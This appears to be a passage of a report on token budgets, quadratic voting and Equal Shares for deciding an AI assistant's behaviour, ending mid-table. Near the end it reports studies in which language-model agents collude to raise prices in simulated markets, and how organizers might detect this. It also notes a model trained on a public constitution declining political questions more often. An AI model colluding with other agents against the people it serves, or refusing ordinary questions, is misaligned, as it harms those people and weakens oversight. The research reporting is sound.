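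1. The organizer issues 40 tokens, one for each feature the engineers can build. Four equal groups get 10 tokens each, but the organizer could also give some groups larger shares.
2. Each week, the groups report how much they value the proposed feature.
3. A cost-sharing rule decides whether to build it, who gets to use it and what each user pays. The payments must add up to at least one token, so the groups can't order more than 40 features.
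4. The organizer deducts the payments, and the next week begins.

The proportional rule from the first example would work here, but it invites free-riding. A safer rule is to charge the largest set of groups willing to split the cost equally. If the four groups report 0.6, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.1, the first three pay a third of a token each and the fourth doesn't get the feature. The first group would gain nothing by reporting 0.4, because it would still pay a third. If the third group reported 0.3 to save tokens, it would lose access to the feature, and the first two would pay half a token each.

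Tokens have no other use, so each group should multiply its values by a constant factor before reporting them, as with pacing in the repeated auctions. A group that reported its plain values and never valued a feature at more than 0.2 would end the 80 weeks with all its tokens unspent.

Onyeze and colleagues prove that some set of factors makes every group's expected spending match its budget. If the other groups keep using their factors, a group can gain almost nothing by switching to any other strategy. This holds if there are many rounds and the cost-sharing rule is strategyproof when people pay with money, as the equal-split rule is.

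The outcome is then within a margin of H_n − 1 of the core, where n is the number of participants and H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For four participants, the margin is about 1.08, so no set of participants could use its own tokens to give every member more than 2.08 times what that member gets now, apart from a small error that shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

That guarantee is fairly weak, since a group might get less than half of what it could have arranged with others. In the worst case, each of the four groups has ten weeks in which it values the feature at 1 and nobody else wants it. In the other 40 weeks, the groups value the feature at just under 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, in random order. Under the equal-split rule, the groups never build these shared features, because no set of groups is willing to split the cost equally. Each group spends its 10 tokens on its own ten features,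 for a benefit of 10. If they had built the 40 shared features instead, each would have received about 20.8 on average.

The promise also gets weaker as more participants join. The factor is 2.9 for ten participants and 5.2 for a hundred, so the hospital would do better to give tokens to four groups than to 1,100 people. Onyeze and colleagues prove that, in their design, no other strategyproof cost-sharing rule that meets a few mild conditions can improve on this bound. The proportional rule reaches the core almost exactly, but only if groups can do nothing except choose their factor. The organizer could enforce this by having software report for the groups, but the software would need to know each group's true values.

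The equilibrium may not be the only one, because if some groups spend too quickly, the others may do best to spend quickly as well. Like the results for repeated auctions, the proof assumes that values are independent from one round to the next. It also assumes that no feature harms anyone. The doctors who oppose early test results could refuse to pay for them but could not vote against them.

### Which behaviors a developer can withhold

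The equal-split rule discourages free-riding only because the organizer can lock out groups that don't pay. If everybody got the feature anyway, the third group could safely report zero whenever the others were willing to pay. Onyeze and colleagues note that for goods nobody can withhold, classic theorems rule out any mechanism that is efficient and strategyproof and collects exactly the cost.

A developer can withhold some AI behaviors from particular users but not others:

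| Behavior | Can it differ between users? |
|---|---|
| Length, reading level and language of private answers | Yes, through settings |
| Extra tools, such as medication reminders | Yes, by account |
| Early access to a new version | Yes |
| Wording of a note that patients and doctors both read | No, unless the assistant writes two notes |
| What the model learned in training | Only if the developer trains separate versions |
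| Refusal to help someone make a weapon | Technically yes, but the rule protects people who aren't users |
| Whether to build the system at all | No |

The side effects of a decision also cannot be confined to the people who voted for it. Bachmann and colleagues note that the choice of model architecture affects a system's environmental impact. Nobody can opt out of that impact.

Users can choose the behaviors in the first row for themselves, so the scheme suits a fairly narrow set of features that are expensive to develop but easy to withhold. Even for these features, excluding people is wasteful, because letting one more group use a finished feature may cost almost nothing. A hospital that denied patients plain-language notes because they had spent their tokens elsewhere would also have trouble justifying the decision.

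### The Method of Equal Shares

Cities have a similar problem when residents vote on how to spend part of the public budget, a practice called *participatory budgeting*. It began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989 and has spread to more than 7,000 jurisdictions, according to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026). Most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, which can leave large groups of residents with none of the projects they voted for.

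Dominik Peters, Grzegorz Pierczyński and Piotr Skowron introduced an alternative in 2021, the *Method of Equal Shares*. It is in effect a token budget that an algorithm spends on each voter's behalf:

1. Voters mark the projects they approve of.
2. The algorithm divides the budget equally among the voters.
3. For each project, it works out what supporters would have to pay if they split the cost equally. Supporters who can't afford that pay everything they have left, and the others make up the difference.
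4. It funds the project with the lowest price per supporter and deducts the payments.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until no project's supporters can pay for it.

Suppose a panel of six patients and four nurses decides how the hospital's engineers will spend 120 hours. Each member controls 12 of them.

| Improvement | Hours needed | Supporters | Hours per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice input | 36 | 6 patients | 6 |
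| Medication reminders | 36 | 5 patients | 7.2 |
| Translation | 48 | 6 patients | 8 |
| Shift summaries | 40 | 4 nurses | 10 |

If the hospital counted votes, the first three improvements would use up all 120 hours and the nurses would get nothing. Under Equal Shares, the algorithm funds voice input first, which leaves each patient with 6 hours. The patients then have too few hours left to fund translation or reminders, but the nurses can still fund shift summaries.

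That leaves 44 hours unused. To avoid this, organizers usually raise everyone's budget little by little and rerun the method, stopping before the chosen projects exceed the total available. If each panel member gets 13.2 hours instead of 12, the patients also have enough for reminders, and the three improvements together take 112 hours. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (Papasotiropoulos, Pishbin and colleagues, 2024) instead lets supporters overspend their shares by a limited amount.

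The method guarantees *extended justified representation*, which means that if a group's combined share could cover a set of projects that all its members approve of, at least one member must get at least that many approved projects. The four nurses control 48 hours and all want an improvement that takes 40, so they can't end up with nothing. The same reasoning then applies to the rest of the group, whose claim is only slightly smaller, so the guarantee is stronger than "at least one member" suggests. It is still weaker than the core, which would require that no group's share could cover an alternative that every member preferred.

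*Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting* (2026) describes Equal Shares as the only known rule that gives this guarantee for approval ballots and runs in polynomial time, so in practice a computer can handle large elections. The exact guarantee doesn't cover every version, though. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, a guide for cities, describes a variant that starts with the most popular affordable project instead of the one with the lowest price per supporter. This variant counts a supporter who can afford only half of an equal payment as half a vote.

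### Results in Wieliczka and Aarau

In April 2023, Wieliczka, Poland, became the first city to use the method, dividing 1 million zloty (about €220,000) among environmental projects. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023), an analysis by a team that included all three inventors, compares the result with what the usual count would have produced from the same ballots. Later that year, Aarau, Switzerland, used the method for a budget of about CHF 50,000. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods*, studied that vote, which they had helped the city design.

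| | Wieliczka | Aarau |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 6,586 | 1,703 |
| Projects on the ballot | 64 | 33 |
| Projects funded | 30 | 17 |
| Projects the usual count would have funded | 23 | 7 |
| Areas that the usual count would have left out | The south of the municipality | Every district except the center |

In Wieliczka, 18% of voters got none of the projects they voted for, compared with 28% under the usual count. About half of the voters had chosen only one project, which makes it hard for any method to satisfy them. Among those who chose at least two, the figures were 9% and 15%.

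The number of funded projects is less informative, because skipping one expensive project frees money for many cheap ones. In Aarau, a habitat for wild bees was the third most popular project, with support from 34% of voters, but it lost because it would have taken 40% of the budget. Similarly, if an AI developer used Equal Shares to choose improvements, a costly safety feature that many people wanted could lose to a dozen small conveniences.

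People in Aarau seem to have liked the method once they saw its results. The share who preferred it to the usual count rose from 54% before the vote to 80% afterwards, and the share who thought it fairer rose from 45% to 89%. Even supporters of the bee habitat tended to prefer it. But only 53% said they understood how it picks winners, and only 41% thought it fair that popular projects can have trouble getting funded. The 89% may therefore reflect approval of the results more than of the method's principle.

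How a city announces the method can also affect what people propose. Aarau told residents in advance that cheaper projects would need fewer votes, and the average proposal took up about half as much of the budget as in earlier votes elsewhere. The comparisons based on fixed ballots do not measure this effect.

Equal Shares can also combine personal and group budgets, which may suit a hospital that is unsure which to use. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a committee of 38 residents who awarded CHF 378,901 to 43 projects. Each resident had an equal budget. The residents also formed groups around eight fields of impact, and each group's budget depended on how important the residents thought its field was.

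### Free-riding on a popular project

Equal Shares does not prevent free-riding. Supporters of a winning project pay for it from their voting budgets, so a voter can save some of her budget by leaving a sure winner off her ballot. Flanigan and Volić warn that proportional rules may encourage people to approve only their highest priorities.

Wieliczka's published accounts show how much free-riding could matter. Supporters of one losing project had 49,998 zloty left, 2 short of its 50,000 zloty cost. About half of them had also voted for a popular plan to restore green areas, which took roughly 200 zloty from each. If a few had left that plan off their ballots, the group could have afforded the losing project. It might still have failed, because the city had less than 5,000 zloty left and another project would have had to lose its funding. But voters who read these accounts could learn to leave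 popular projects off their ballots next time.

The accounts are useful because supporters of a losing project can use them to see exactly where their money went. A developer could publish the same information about its users' choices, though this would also help people who want to manipulate the system.

### Taking turns over many decisions

Written guidelines aren't priced in engineering hours, but an organizer can give every decision the same price. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, start from the problem that 51% of voters can win every vote if they agree on everything. They want any α% of voters who always agree with each other to get their way on about α% of the decisions. They study three rules that differ in their guarantees and in how much information they need.

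| Rule | How it decides | What it needs to know | What it guarantees a group of α% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Charges each decision to its supporters, and picks options so that nobody's total gets too high | Nothing about later decisions | At least one member likes the result on about α% of decisions, but not always the same member |
| Method of Equal Shares | Gives everyone a budget, which pays for the decisions they support | The number of decisions | Some member likes about α% of the results |
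| Proportional approval voting | Chooses all the results together, and counts each extra win for a voter less than the last | Everyone's views on every decision | Some member likes about α% of the results; groups that agree only some of the time get a smaller guarantee |

*Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (Lackner, Maly and Nardi, 2023) illustrates the third rule with an example of four decisions in which 66 voters always want option a, 33 always want b and one always wants c. The rule counts a voter's first win as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and the fourth as 1/4. A fourth win for the majority would add 66 × 1/4 = 16.5 points, while a first win for the group of 33 would add 33, so the rule gives the majority three decisions and the group of 33 one. A rule that always helped the least satisfied voter first would give the majority two decisions and the other two groups one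 each, so the single voter would have as much influence as the group of 33.

Any rule that compensates people for losing gives them a reason to pretend they lost. Suppose all four groups in the hospital want the assistant to name its sources. On the next question, the patients and nurses want one option and the doctors and administrators want the other. If everyone is honest, each group enters the second vote with a weight of 1/2 and the result is a tie. If the doctors instead vote against naming sources, the proposal still passes, but they count as losers and keep a weight of 1. Their side then wins the second vote by 1.5 to 1.

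Lackner and colleagues prove that this kind of free-riding is possible under every rule in two broad families, except the one that simply counts votes. Free-riding can backfire, because a false vote changes later results in ways that are hard to predict. In their simulations of 20 voters deciding 20 issues one after another, it helped the free-rider more often than it hurt, but the risk was considerable. They also show that working out whether a false vote will help is computationally hard. That may deter a patient voting on paper, but they acknowledge that modern software can often solve such problems.

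Chandak and colleagues also tested their rules on judgments about AI behavior. They used the Moral Machine, a survey that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. They trained a model for each country to predict its people's answers, then had the models vote on new cases. Where the countries' views differed enough to matter, proportional rules spread satisfaction more evenly than a single model trained on everyone's answers. Because models cast the votes, the experiment doesn't show whether people would accept the results.

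Taking turns makes sense for crash scenarios that differ from one another, but less sense for a question that recurs. If 30% of the hospital's stakeholders oppose early test results, withholding them from three patients in ten would be proportional but absurd. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) distinguishes between combining people's preferences separately for each decision and combining them once into a scoring rule that applies to every decision. A single rule is more consistent and probably closer to how a trained model works, but the minority's share of influence then has to come from the content of the rule.

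These guarantees also treat every decision as equally important, so the nurses could get their way on a quarter of the decisions and still lose every one they cared about. Aarau let voters divide ten points among projects instead of just approving them, and a hospital could do the same for its guidelines. Equal Shares satisfies only an approximate version of its guarantee with ballots like these.

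## Collusion, bribery and vote selling

Voters can gain influence by working together. Under quadratic voting they can gain a lot, and checking everyone's identity doesn't prevent it.

Suppose a patient and a nurse each have 100 tokens. The patient cares only about early test results and the nurse only about plain language, so each casts √100, or 10, votes on one question. If both instead put 50 tokens on each question, each casts √50, or about 7.1, votes on both. Each question then gets about 14.1 votes, √2 times as many as before. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proves that an equal split is the best such a pair can do.

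With n partners who each care about a different question, everyone puts 100/n tokens on every question, and each question gets

n × √(100/n) = 10√n votes.

Four partners get 20 votes each, and a hundred partners get 100 each. One person with n fake accounts would gain by the same factor as n real partners.

Partners who care about both questions gain less. Suppose one voter would cast 9 votes on the first question and 3 on the second, and her partner would do the reverse, so each spends 90 tokens. If both cast 6 votes on each question, the total on each question stays at 12, but each partner spends only 72 tokens. If each also spent the remaining 18, both totals would rise to 13.4.

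Even voters on opposite sides can make a deal. In the hospital's vote, the patients cast 9 votes for early test results and the nurses cast 3 against. If the patients cast 6 and the nurses none, early test results still win by 6 votes, and the patients save 45 tokens and the nurses 9 to use on other rules. Georgescu and colleagues describe both kinds of deal and expect that some profitable swap is possible in almost every real election, because people's preferences rarely align perfectly.

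### When deals hold without enforcement

All of these deals tempt people to cheat. If the nurses save their 9 tokens and then vote against early test results anyway, the rule fails by one vote. The patient and the nurse who split their tokens have the same problem.

| | Votes for early test results | Votes for plain language |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10 | 10 |
| Both keep the deal | 14.1 | 14.1 |
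| The patient keeps it and the nurse cheats | 7.1 | 17.1 |

If they vote only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. But the deal can hold without enforcement if they expect to vote together again. Suppose each would stop cooperating for good after being cheated, and every extra vote is worth the same to them. By cheating, the nurse gains 2.9 votes now and loses 4.1 in every later round, so she should keep the deal if the chance of another round is always at least 41%. Four hospital groups that vote every year would probably meet that condition.

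A hundred partners have more to gain, but they would struggle to notice if one of them cheated. If one partner puts all her tokens on her own question, the total on every other question drops only from 100 votes to 99.

Georgescu and colleagues cite a result by Weyl that a coalition has to be fairly large to spoil the efficiency of quadratic voting. Their example of such a size is the square root of the population, or about 6,000 people in California. Getting 6,000 strangers to split their tokens as agreed would be hard, but a union that can email its members might manage it. For the hospital's 1,100 patients and staff, the same formula gives a coalition of only 33.

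### Coalitions, secret trades and bribes

Stakeholders can coordinate without cheating. The nurses could announce that they will support early test results if the patients support plain language, or they could make the same deal in secret. A company that runs private clinics could also pay patients to vote for the rule that lets the assistant suggest outside providers.

An open coalition is hard to distinguish from legitimate politics. If the two groups persuade each other that both rules matter, they will sincerely spend tokens on both, and their ballots will look the same as after a trade. Legislators also routinely trade support. A hospital that banned such conversations would lose much of the benefit of consulting people.

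Even open trades have drawbacks. A doctor who spends all 100 tokens against early test results would tie with the patient alone but loses to the pair by 14.1 votes to 10. The votes also no longer show how much people care, since the patient appears to care as much about plain language as about test results. Secret trades are worse because the doctor doesn't know that he needs allies too.

Bribery lets wealth back into a scheme meant to exclude it, and the quadratic price makes it cheap to buy a little influence from many people. Suppose each of the 900 patients has 100 tokens and plans to spend them all on one favorite rule. If a buyer pays a patient to spend one token on the buyer's rule instead, her votes for her favorite fall from 10 to 9.95, while the buyer's rule gains one vote. Buying one token's use from every patient therefore yields 900 votes, compared with 10 from buying the use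 of one patient's entire budget.

Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, find a related problem. When people hold different numbers of governance tokens, a square-root rule can make it cheaper to buy control of a vote. Suppose one person owns 10,000 tokens, 100 others own 100 each, and each small holder would sell all her votes for $5. Under one-token-one-vote, a buyer must pay all 100 small holders a total of $500 to control half of the votes. Under a square-root rule, the large holder has 100 votes and each small holder has 10, so the buyer needs only 55 sellers and $275.

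The result depends on small holders not raising their price when their votes gain weight. Austgen and colleagues think people who take governance seriously would ask for more, while people with little interest in it would not. The theorem doesn't apply when budgets are equal, because the square root leaves everyone with the same share of the votes. Buying one token's worth of votes from each person is still a problem.

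### Votes for sale

A secret ballot makes buying votes risky, because the seller can take the money and vote as she likes. Most blockchain organizations publish votes, so a buyer can check how the seller voted. A program can also make the payment automatically once the promised vote appears, and *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) points to active marketplaces that work this way. Alternatively, sellers can delegate their votes to the buyer in advance. Austgen and colleagues built a prototype that uses confidential hardware to hide such deals, so a buyer wouldn't necessarily leave a public trace.

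LobbyFi openly runs a marketplace for votes. Token holders delegate their votes to it in return for income, and it sells the combined votes one proposal at a time. When a proposal has an identifiable beneficiary, LobbyFi generally charges 1% of the expected gain, according to Colebrander and Nave's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*.

In April 2025, someone paid LobbyFi 5 ether, about $10,000, for the votes of 19.3 million Arbitrum tokens, according to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*. The tokens were worth more than $6.5 million, so the votes cost about 0.15% of the tokens' value. The low price suggests that the sellers cared little about the outcome, and Austgen and colleagues expect bribery to be cheap in that case.

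The buyer used the votes to support a candidate for Arbitrum's oversight committee, who didn't win. In *DAO Discussion*, a thread on Arbitrum's forum, delegates worked out that the purchase had lifted him into the top five of 12 candidates, but there were only three seats. If there had been five, the purchase could have won him a seat.

In another Arbitrum election, the security firm blockful bought votes from LobbyFi for a seat on the council that can make emergency changes to the software. According to blockful's *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security*, the purchase was a test and the firm would resign the seat by default. To keep the firm out, other delegates used votes they had held back. Some participants praised the test, while others objected to experimenting on a council that protects users' money.

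Arbitrum's decisions are relatively hard to sway by buying votes, because major proposals attract about 195 million votes, roughly ten times as many as LobbyFi had to sell. Bribery has worked elsewhere. In 2022, hackers took $80 million from lending pools run by Tribe DAO, which voted to compensate the victims and then reversed its decision. Two of the victims, Olympus DAO and Frax Finance, offered token holders over $9 million for their support, and Tribe DAO then voted for full compensation. Since the victims were asking for money that Tribe DAO had already promised them, it's hard to say that the bribes led to a worse decision.

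Many Arbitrum delegates opposed a ban on vote buying, arguing that people would keep trading votes in secret and that token holders may do what they like with their property. The property argument wouldn't apply to a hospital that issues tokens only for voting, because the patients never bought them. But a ban would still be hard to enforce. One delegate in *DAO Discussion* notes that someone might buy votes for the worst candidate to make a committee fail, and that this would look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

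### Quadratic funding at Gitcoin

Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, has years of experience with coordination among donors. It adopted *quadratic funding*, in which a sponsor adds more matching money when a project has more donors. The formula in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) adds the square roots of a project's donations and squares the total, as Chandra and colleagues do with support for an AI agent. One donation of $100 therefore produces $100 in total funding, while 100 donations of $1 produce $10,000. Gitcoin scales the matching payments to fit a fixed pot, usually $50,000–200,000 per round.

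The formula rewards the same kind of pooling as quadratic voting. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) gives the example of two project owners with $100 each. If each gives $100 to their own project, each project gets $100, but if each splits the money equally between the two projects, each project gets (√50 + √50)² = $200. If 25 owners each give $4 to all 25 projects, every project gets $2,500, as long as the matching pot is large enough. An owner who kept to this deal would break even if only four of the other 24 gave her project the agreed $4, so large deals can survive a lot of cheating.

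Sharing the proceeds equally is less stable. Buterin and colleagues imagine 100 people who each give $1,000 to a sham project under a formula that pays out a tenth of the full amount. The project receives $1 million, or $10,000 per member. A member who secretly gives nothing still receives about $9,800 and saves $1,000. Without monitoring, the scheme should fail, though it may survive among friends or colleagues who trust one another.

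Donors can distort the results without making any deal. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) gives an example in which two people benefit from one project and only one person benefits from another, but her project can take almost the whole pot if she has many friends who donate for her sake. Miller and colleagues also interviewed eight volunteers who managed funding rounds on Gitcoin, and six said the formula favored popular projects too much.

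Gitcoin also checks identities, but *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024) notes that donors could still collude even if every account belonged to a different person. In late 2023, Gitcoin introduced a formula that discounts donations from people in the same group. Suppose four people each give $25 to a project and nobody belongs to more than one group. The table shows the matching money before scaling.

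| Donors | Old formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|
| Four people from four groups | $300 | $300 |
| Two people from each of two groups | $300 | $100 |
| Four people from one group | $300 | $0 |

Gitcoin had little information about its donors, so its matching formula treats everyone who gives to the same project as a group. Someone who gives to several projects belongs partly to several groups. If all of a project's donors give only to that project, it gets no matching money, even if it has many donors and all of them are honest.

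Round managers could use either formula or blend the two. They used the new formula or a blend in 32 of the 38 rounds that followed, and those 32 rounds paid out about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. All eight interviewees thought the new formula distributed money better. One complained that it penalizes people who independently reach the same conclusion, and four worried that it gave people less reason to take part.

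These results are promising, but Miller and colleagues designed the formula they were evaluating, and they report no measured rate of fraud or coordination under either version. The interviews suggest that managers preferred the results but can't show how much collusion the change prevented.

### Why scarce items are less exposed

Colluders gain less in token auctions and course markets, because the hundredth token buys as much as the first. Two departments with 100 tokens each have a combined buying power of 200 tokens whether or not they cooperate.

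Departments can still agree not to bid against each other. If cardiology and surgery take turns asking for the evening test slot, each can win it with few tokens and save the rest to outbid pediatrics later. In an ordinary auction, such an agreement takes money from the seller. A token auction has no seller who needs the revenue, so if all the departments join in, they have only agreed on how to share.

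The repeated auctions described earlier also give some protection to a participant outside the colluding group. If her needs are independent and unpredictable, she can secure about half of her ideal utility even if everyone else works against her. Quadratic voting gives a lone voter no such guarantee, because a large enough coalition can beat her on every question.

In course markets, friends could coordinate their reports to hold down the price of a course they want. Two students among 500 would probably have little effect on prices, but two departments among six could have a large one. The search for profitable lies in business school course markets didn't cover groups that coordinate their reports.

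### What the remedies cost honest groups

Georgescu and colleagues recommend secret ballots that voters can't use to prove how they voted. Cryptographic voting systems can let a patient check that the hospital counted her ballot without giving her a receipt she could show to a buyer. Neither a briber nor a trading partner can then tell whether she voted as she promised.

Such ballots make sense for individual patients but not for representatives, whose votes need to be public for the same reason as in Colorado. With only four groups, the totals may also reveal how each one voted. Secrecy also doesn't stop a company from promising every patient a free checkup if its preferred rule passes, because the company would only need to know the result, not how anyone voted.

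Discounting similar votes is riskier for a hospital than for Gitcoin. The 100 patients with a chronic illness may vote alike because they have the same needs, and a discount would weaken the kind of minority that token budgets are meant to help. Colluders could avoid the discount by adding a few unrelated votes to make their ballots look different.

Buterin and colleagues suggest auditing small groups that receive unusually large amounts, with penalties much larger than the fraud. But honest small groups would then face the most scrutiny, and auditors would need to see votes that the hospital might want to keep secret. The Arbitrum delegate who worried about buyers' intentions also asked who would trace the purchases and who would judge the results. A hospital's administrators would be a poor choice because they have their own tokens and opinions.

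Caps on votes can restrict honest voters more than colluding ones. If the hospital allowed at most 7 votes per person on each question, the patient and the nurse who split their tokens would each drop only from 7.1 votes to 7, while an honest voter who cared about a single question would drop from 10 to 7. Some Arbitrum delegates proposed a different cap, which would limit how many votes a voter could give any one candidate and send the rest to her other choices. This would have weakened LobbyFi's purchase, but it would also have limited large holders who hadn't bought any votes.

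An organizer could also give up the quadratic price. Optimism, a blockchain organization that lets selected voters reward useful projects, used quadratic voting in its first round, averages in its second and medians in the next two. Yu and colleagues show that averages work like a flat price if the organizer counts zeros, so pooling brings no advantage. But people then have more reason to give everything to one favorite project. With medians, opponents can lower a project's median by giving it tiny amounts if the organizer ignores zeros.

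The best compromise for the hospital is probably secret ballots for individuals and published votes for representatives. The hospital could allow open coalitions but ban payments from outsiders. Groups could still make secret trades, and with only four groups, they might do so often.

### AI agents that bid for people

People may let AI agents spend their tokens, an arrangement *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes for allocating computing power and other resources. Agents could search thousands of ballots for profitable vote trades and record every broken promise, which would make deals easier to find and sustain. Experiments on collusion between AI agents have so far used simulated markets with prices and profits, not votes or token budgets.

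In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language model agents acted as buyers and sellers. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could talk to one another. Pressure to make more profit increased collusion, while regulatory oversight reduced it. A hospital could monitor messages between agents on its own system, but it couldn't easily monitor messages they sent elsewhere.

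*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) finds that learning algorithms in simulated markets can settle on outcomes more profitable than competition would allow, even though nobody designed them to collude. The effect was most noticeable when limits on the electricity network were binding. The paper describes its results as an alarm bell rather than conclusive evidence.

The number of agents matters. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) measured how far language-model agents that valued future profits raised prices.

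| Number of agents | Price increase |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

This is a warning for schemes with a few large groups, such as the hospital's. Giving each of the 900 patients an agent might help, but if most of them used the same company's agent, they might behave more like a few participants.

Mixing different kinds of agents might help prevent collusion, but the evidence is inconsistent. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that language models couldn't sustain collusion with simpler learning algorithms, which didn't respond to their signals. In the double auctions, however, groups that mixed different language models weren't always less prone to collusion than groups that used only one. Since people would probably choose among several language models, an organizer shouldn't rely on variety to prevent collusion.

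High prices alone don't prove that agents are colluding. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how agents would react if one of them stopped cooperating. Agents that failed to learn to compete might produce the same prices without punishing anyone. An organizer could test for collusion before a real vote by making one agent break a deal and watching whether the others retaliate.

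## From token totals to model behavior

The hospital's quadratic vote on its four rules ended with totals of +2, +8, +16 and −8. Those totals don't change the assistant until engineers turn them into something a model can learn from or software can enforce. Voting theory mostly covers how to reach the totals, but a developer can still decide a great deal afterward.

| What stakeholders settle | What tokens buy | How closely the model follows | What the developer still decides |
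|---|---|---|---|
| Written guidelines | A place for a rule in the text, or more weight for it | Loosely, because the model learns the rules from examples | Wording, training examples, conflicts between rules |
| Weights in training | More weight for a group's judgments | It depends on the training settings | Who judges what, and how strongly to train |
| Choices while the model runs | Sources, settings, or a chance to decide an answer | Exactly for settings, loosely for the text | Which choices to offer |

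### A public constitution without tokens

The best-documented case of public input being used to train a model involved no tokens. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024), researchers from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults how an AI chatbot should behave. The sample matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography, but the researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them, about 38 each.

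The researchers made many decisions between the voting and the training:

1. They wrote 21 statements to start the process, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution.
2. They removed duplicates and nonsense, along with hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275. One casualty was a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing.
3. They used software to sort participants into two opinion groups, and scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it.
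4. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cutoff at a score of 0.723.
5. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Multiplying the shares protects the smaller opinion group, since its agreement counts as much as the larger group's. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.72 and just miss the cutoff. But the score doesn't reflect how much anyone cares about a statement. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they gave all the principles equal weight, even though people probably care more about some than others. They mention that training could instead use some principles more often than others, which would suit tokens. A principle with 10% of the votes could then guide 10%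 of the comparisons between answers.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| Math test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, relative to an existing Claude model | +6 | +8 |
| Harmlessness, relative to the same model | 0 | +22 |
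| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher |
| Match with Americans' political opinions | 2–3 points lower for every political group | Higher |

With this gap in harmlessness, raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. The gap is barely significant, and the paper labels the harmlessness score inconsistently, so the result deserves little weight.

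The last row is more surprising, because principles chosen by Americans made the model's answers less like those of Americans. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public's principles stressed impartiality, which led the model to decline political questions more often. Many participants may have wanted that, but others who voted for an unbiased chatbot may not have expected it to refuse to answer.

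Other differences between the models also fit their constitutions. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. However, Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles, so the experiment shows that public input can change a model, but not that it produces the particular changes people vote for.

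They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. At the hospital, the rules on plain language and on naming sources both passed, but a note full of citations is hard to read. The rule on sources won by twice as many votes, but this kind of training would not include that information.

### Weighting people's judgments

A developer could instead use tokens to decide whose comparisons count most in training. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, show how such weights work. For each comparison, the training software calculates a *loss*, which is large if the model leans toward the answer that the rater rejected. Sana and colleagues average the losses for each rater, so a person who makes 500 comparisons counts no more than one who makes 50. Training then minimizes

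(w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where Lᵢ is rater i's average loss and wᵢ is that rater's weight. In their scheme, the weight is the rater's chance of selection in a lottery for a demographically representative panel. An organizer could use token shares instead.

Sana and colleagues trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and judged them against the public constitution from Huang and colleagues' project. Models trained on weighted comparisons did better than models trained on everyone's comparisons without weights. Models trained only on the comparisons of one representative panel of 145 people did better still, and the differences grew with model size. Weighting comparisons can therefore affect behavior, at least in fairly small models.

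The developer could also train a separate reward model for each group and add up the scores, weighted by each group's tokens. This works only if the scores share a scale. If the nurses' model scores answers from 0 to 10 and the patients' model scores them from 0 to 1, the nurses' scores will dominate the total even with equal weights.

Precise weights are also of little use if the judgments being weighted don't express real preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' answers often don't, especially on the complex moral questions that matter most.

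Even sincere comparisons don't record how much people care. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how far this can lower average satisfaction. Suppose each user makes one comparison, and would choose an answer worth 1 to her over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time. The paper's formula implies that no training method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average satisfaction, however many users take part. Standard methods can do much worse when they also have to keep the model close to its starting behavior. Tokens might help, because raters could spend more of them on the comparisons they care about.

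### What 60% of the tokens buys

It seems natural to make influence proportional to tokens, but this could mean several things. Suppose the assistant can write notes in plain or technical language. Groups with 60% of the tokens want plain notes, and groups with 40% want technical ones. Each side values its preferred style at 1 and the other at 0, so the average reward, weighted by tokens, is 0.6 for plain notes and 0.4 for technical ones.

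Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the standard formula for what a model does after ideal training:

chance of an answer ∝ its chance before training × e^(β × reward),

where β is the strength of the training. If the model started out using each style half the time, the odds of a plain note are e^(0.2β) to 1.

| How the developer applies the tokens | Notes in plain language |
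|---|---|
| Averages the rewards and trains weakly (β = 1) | 55% |
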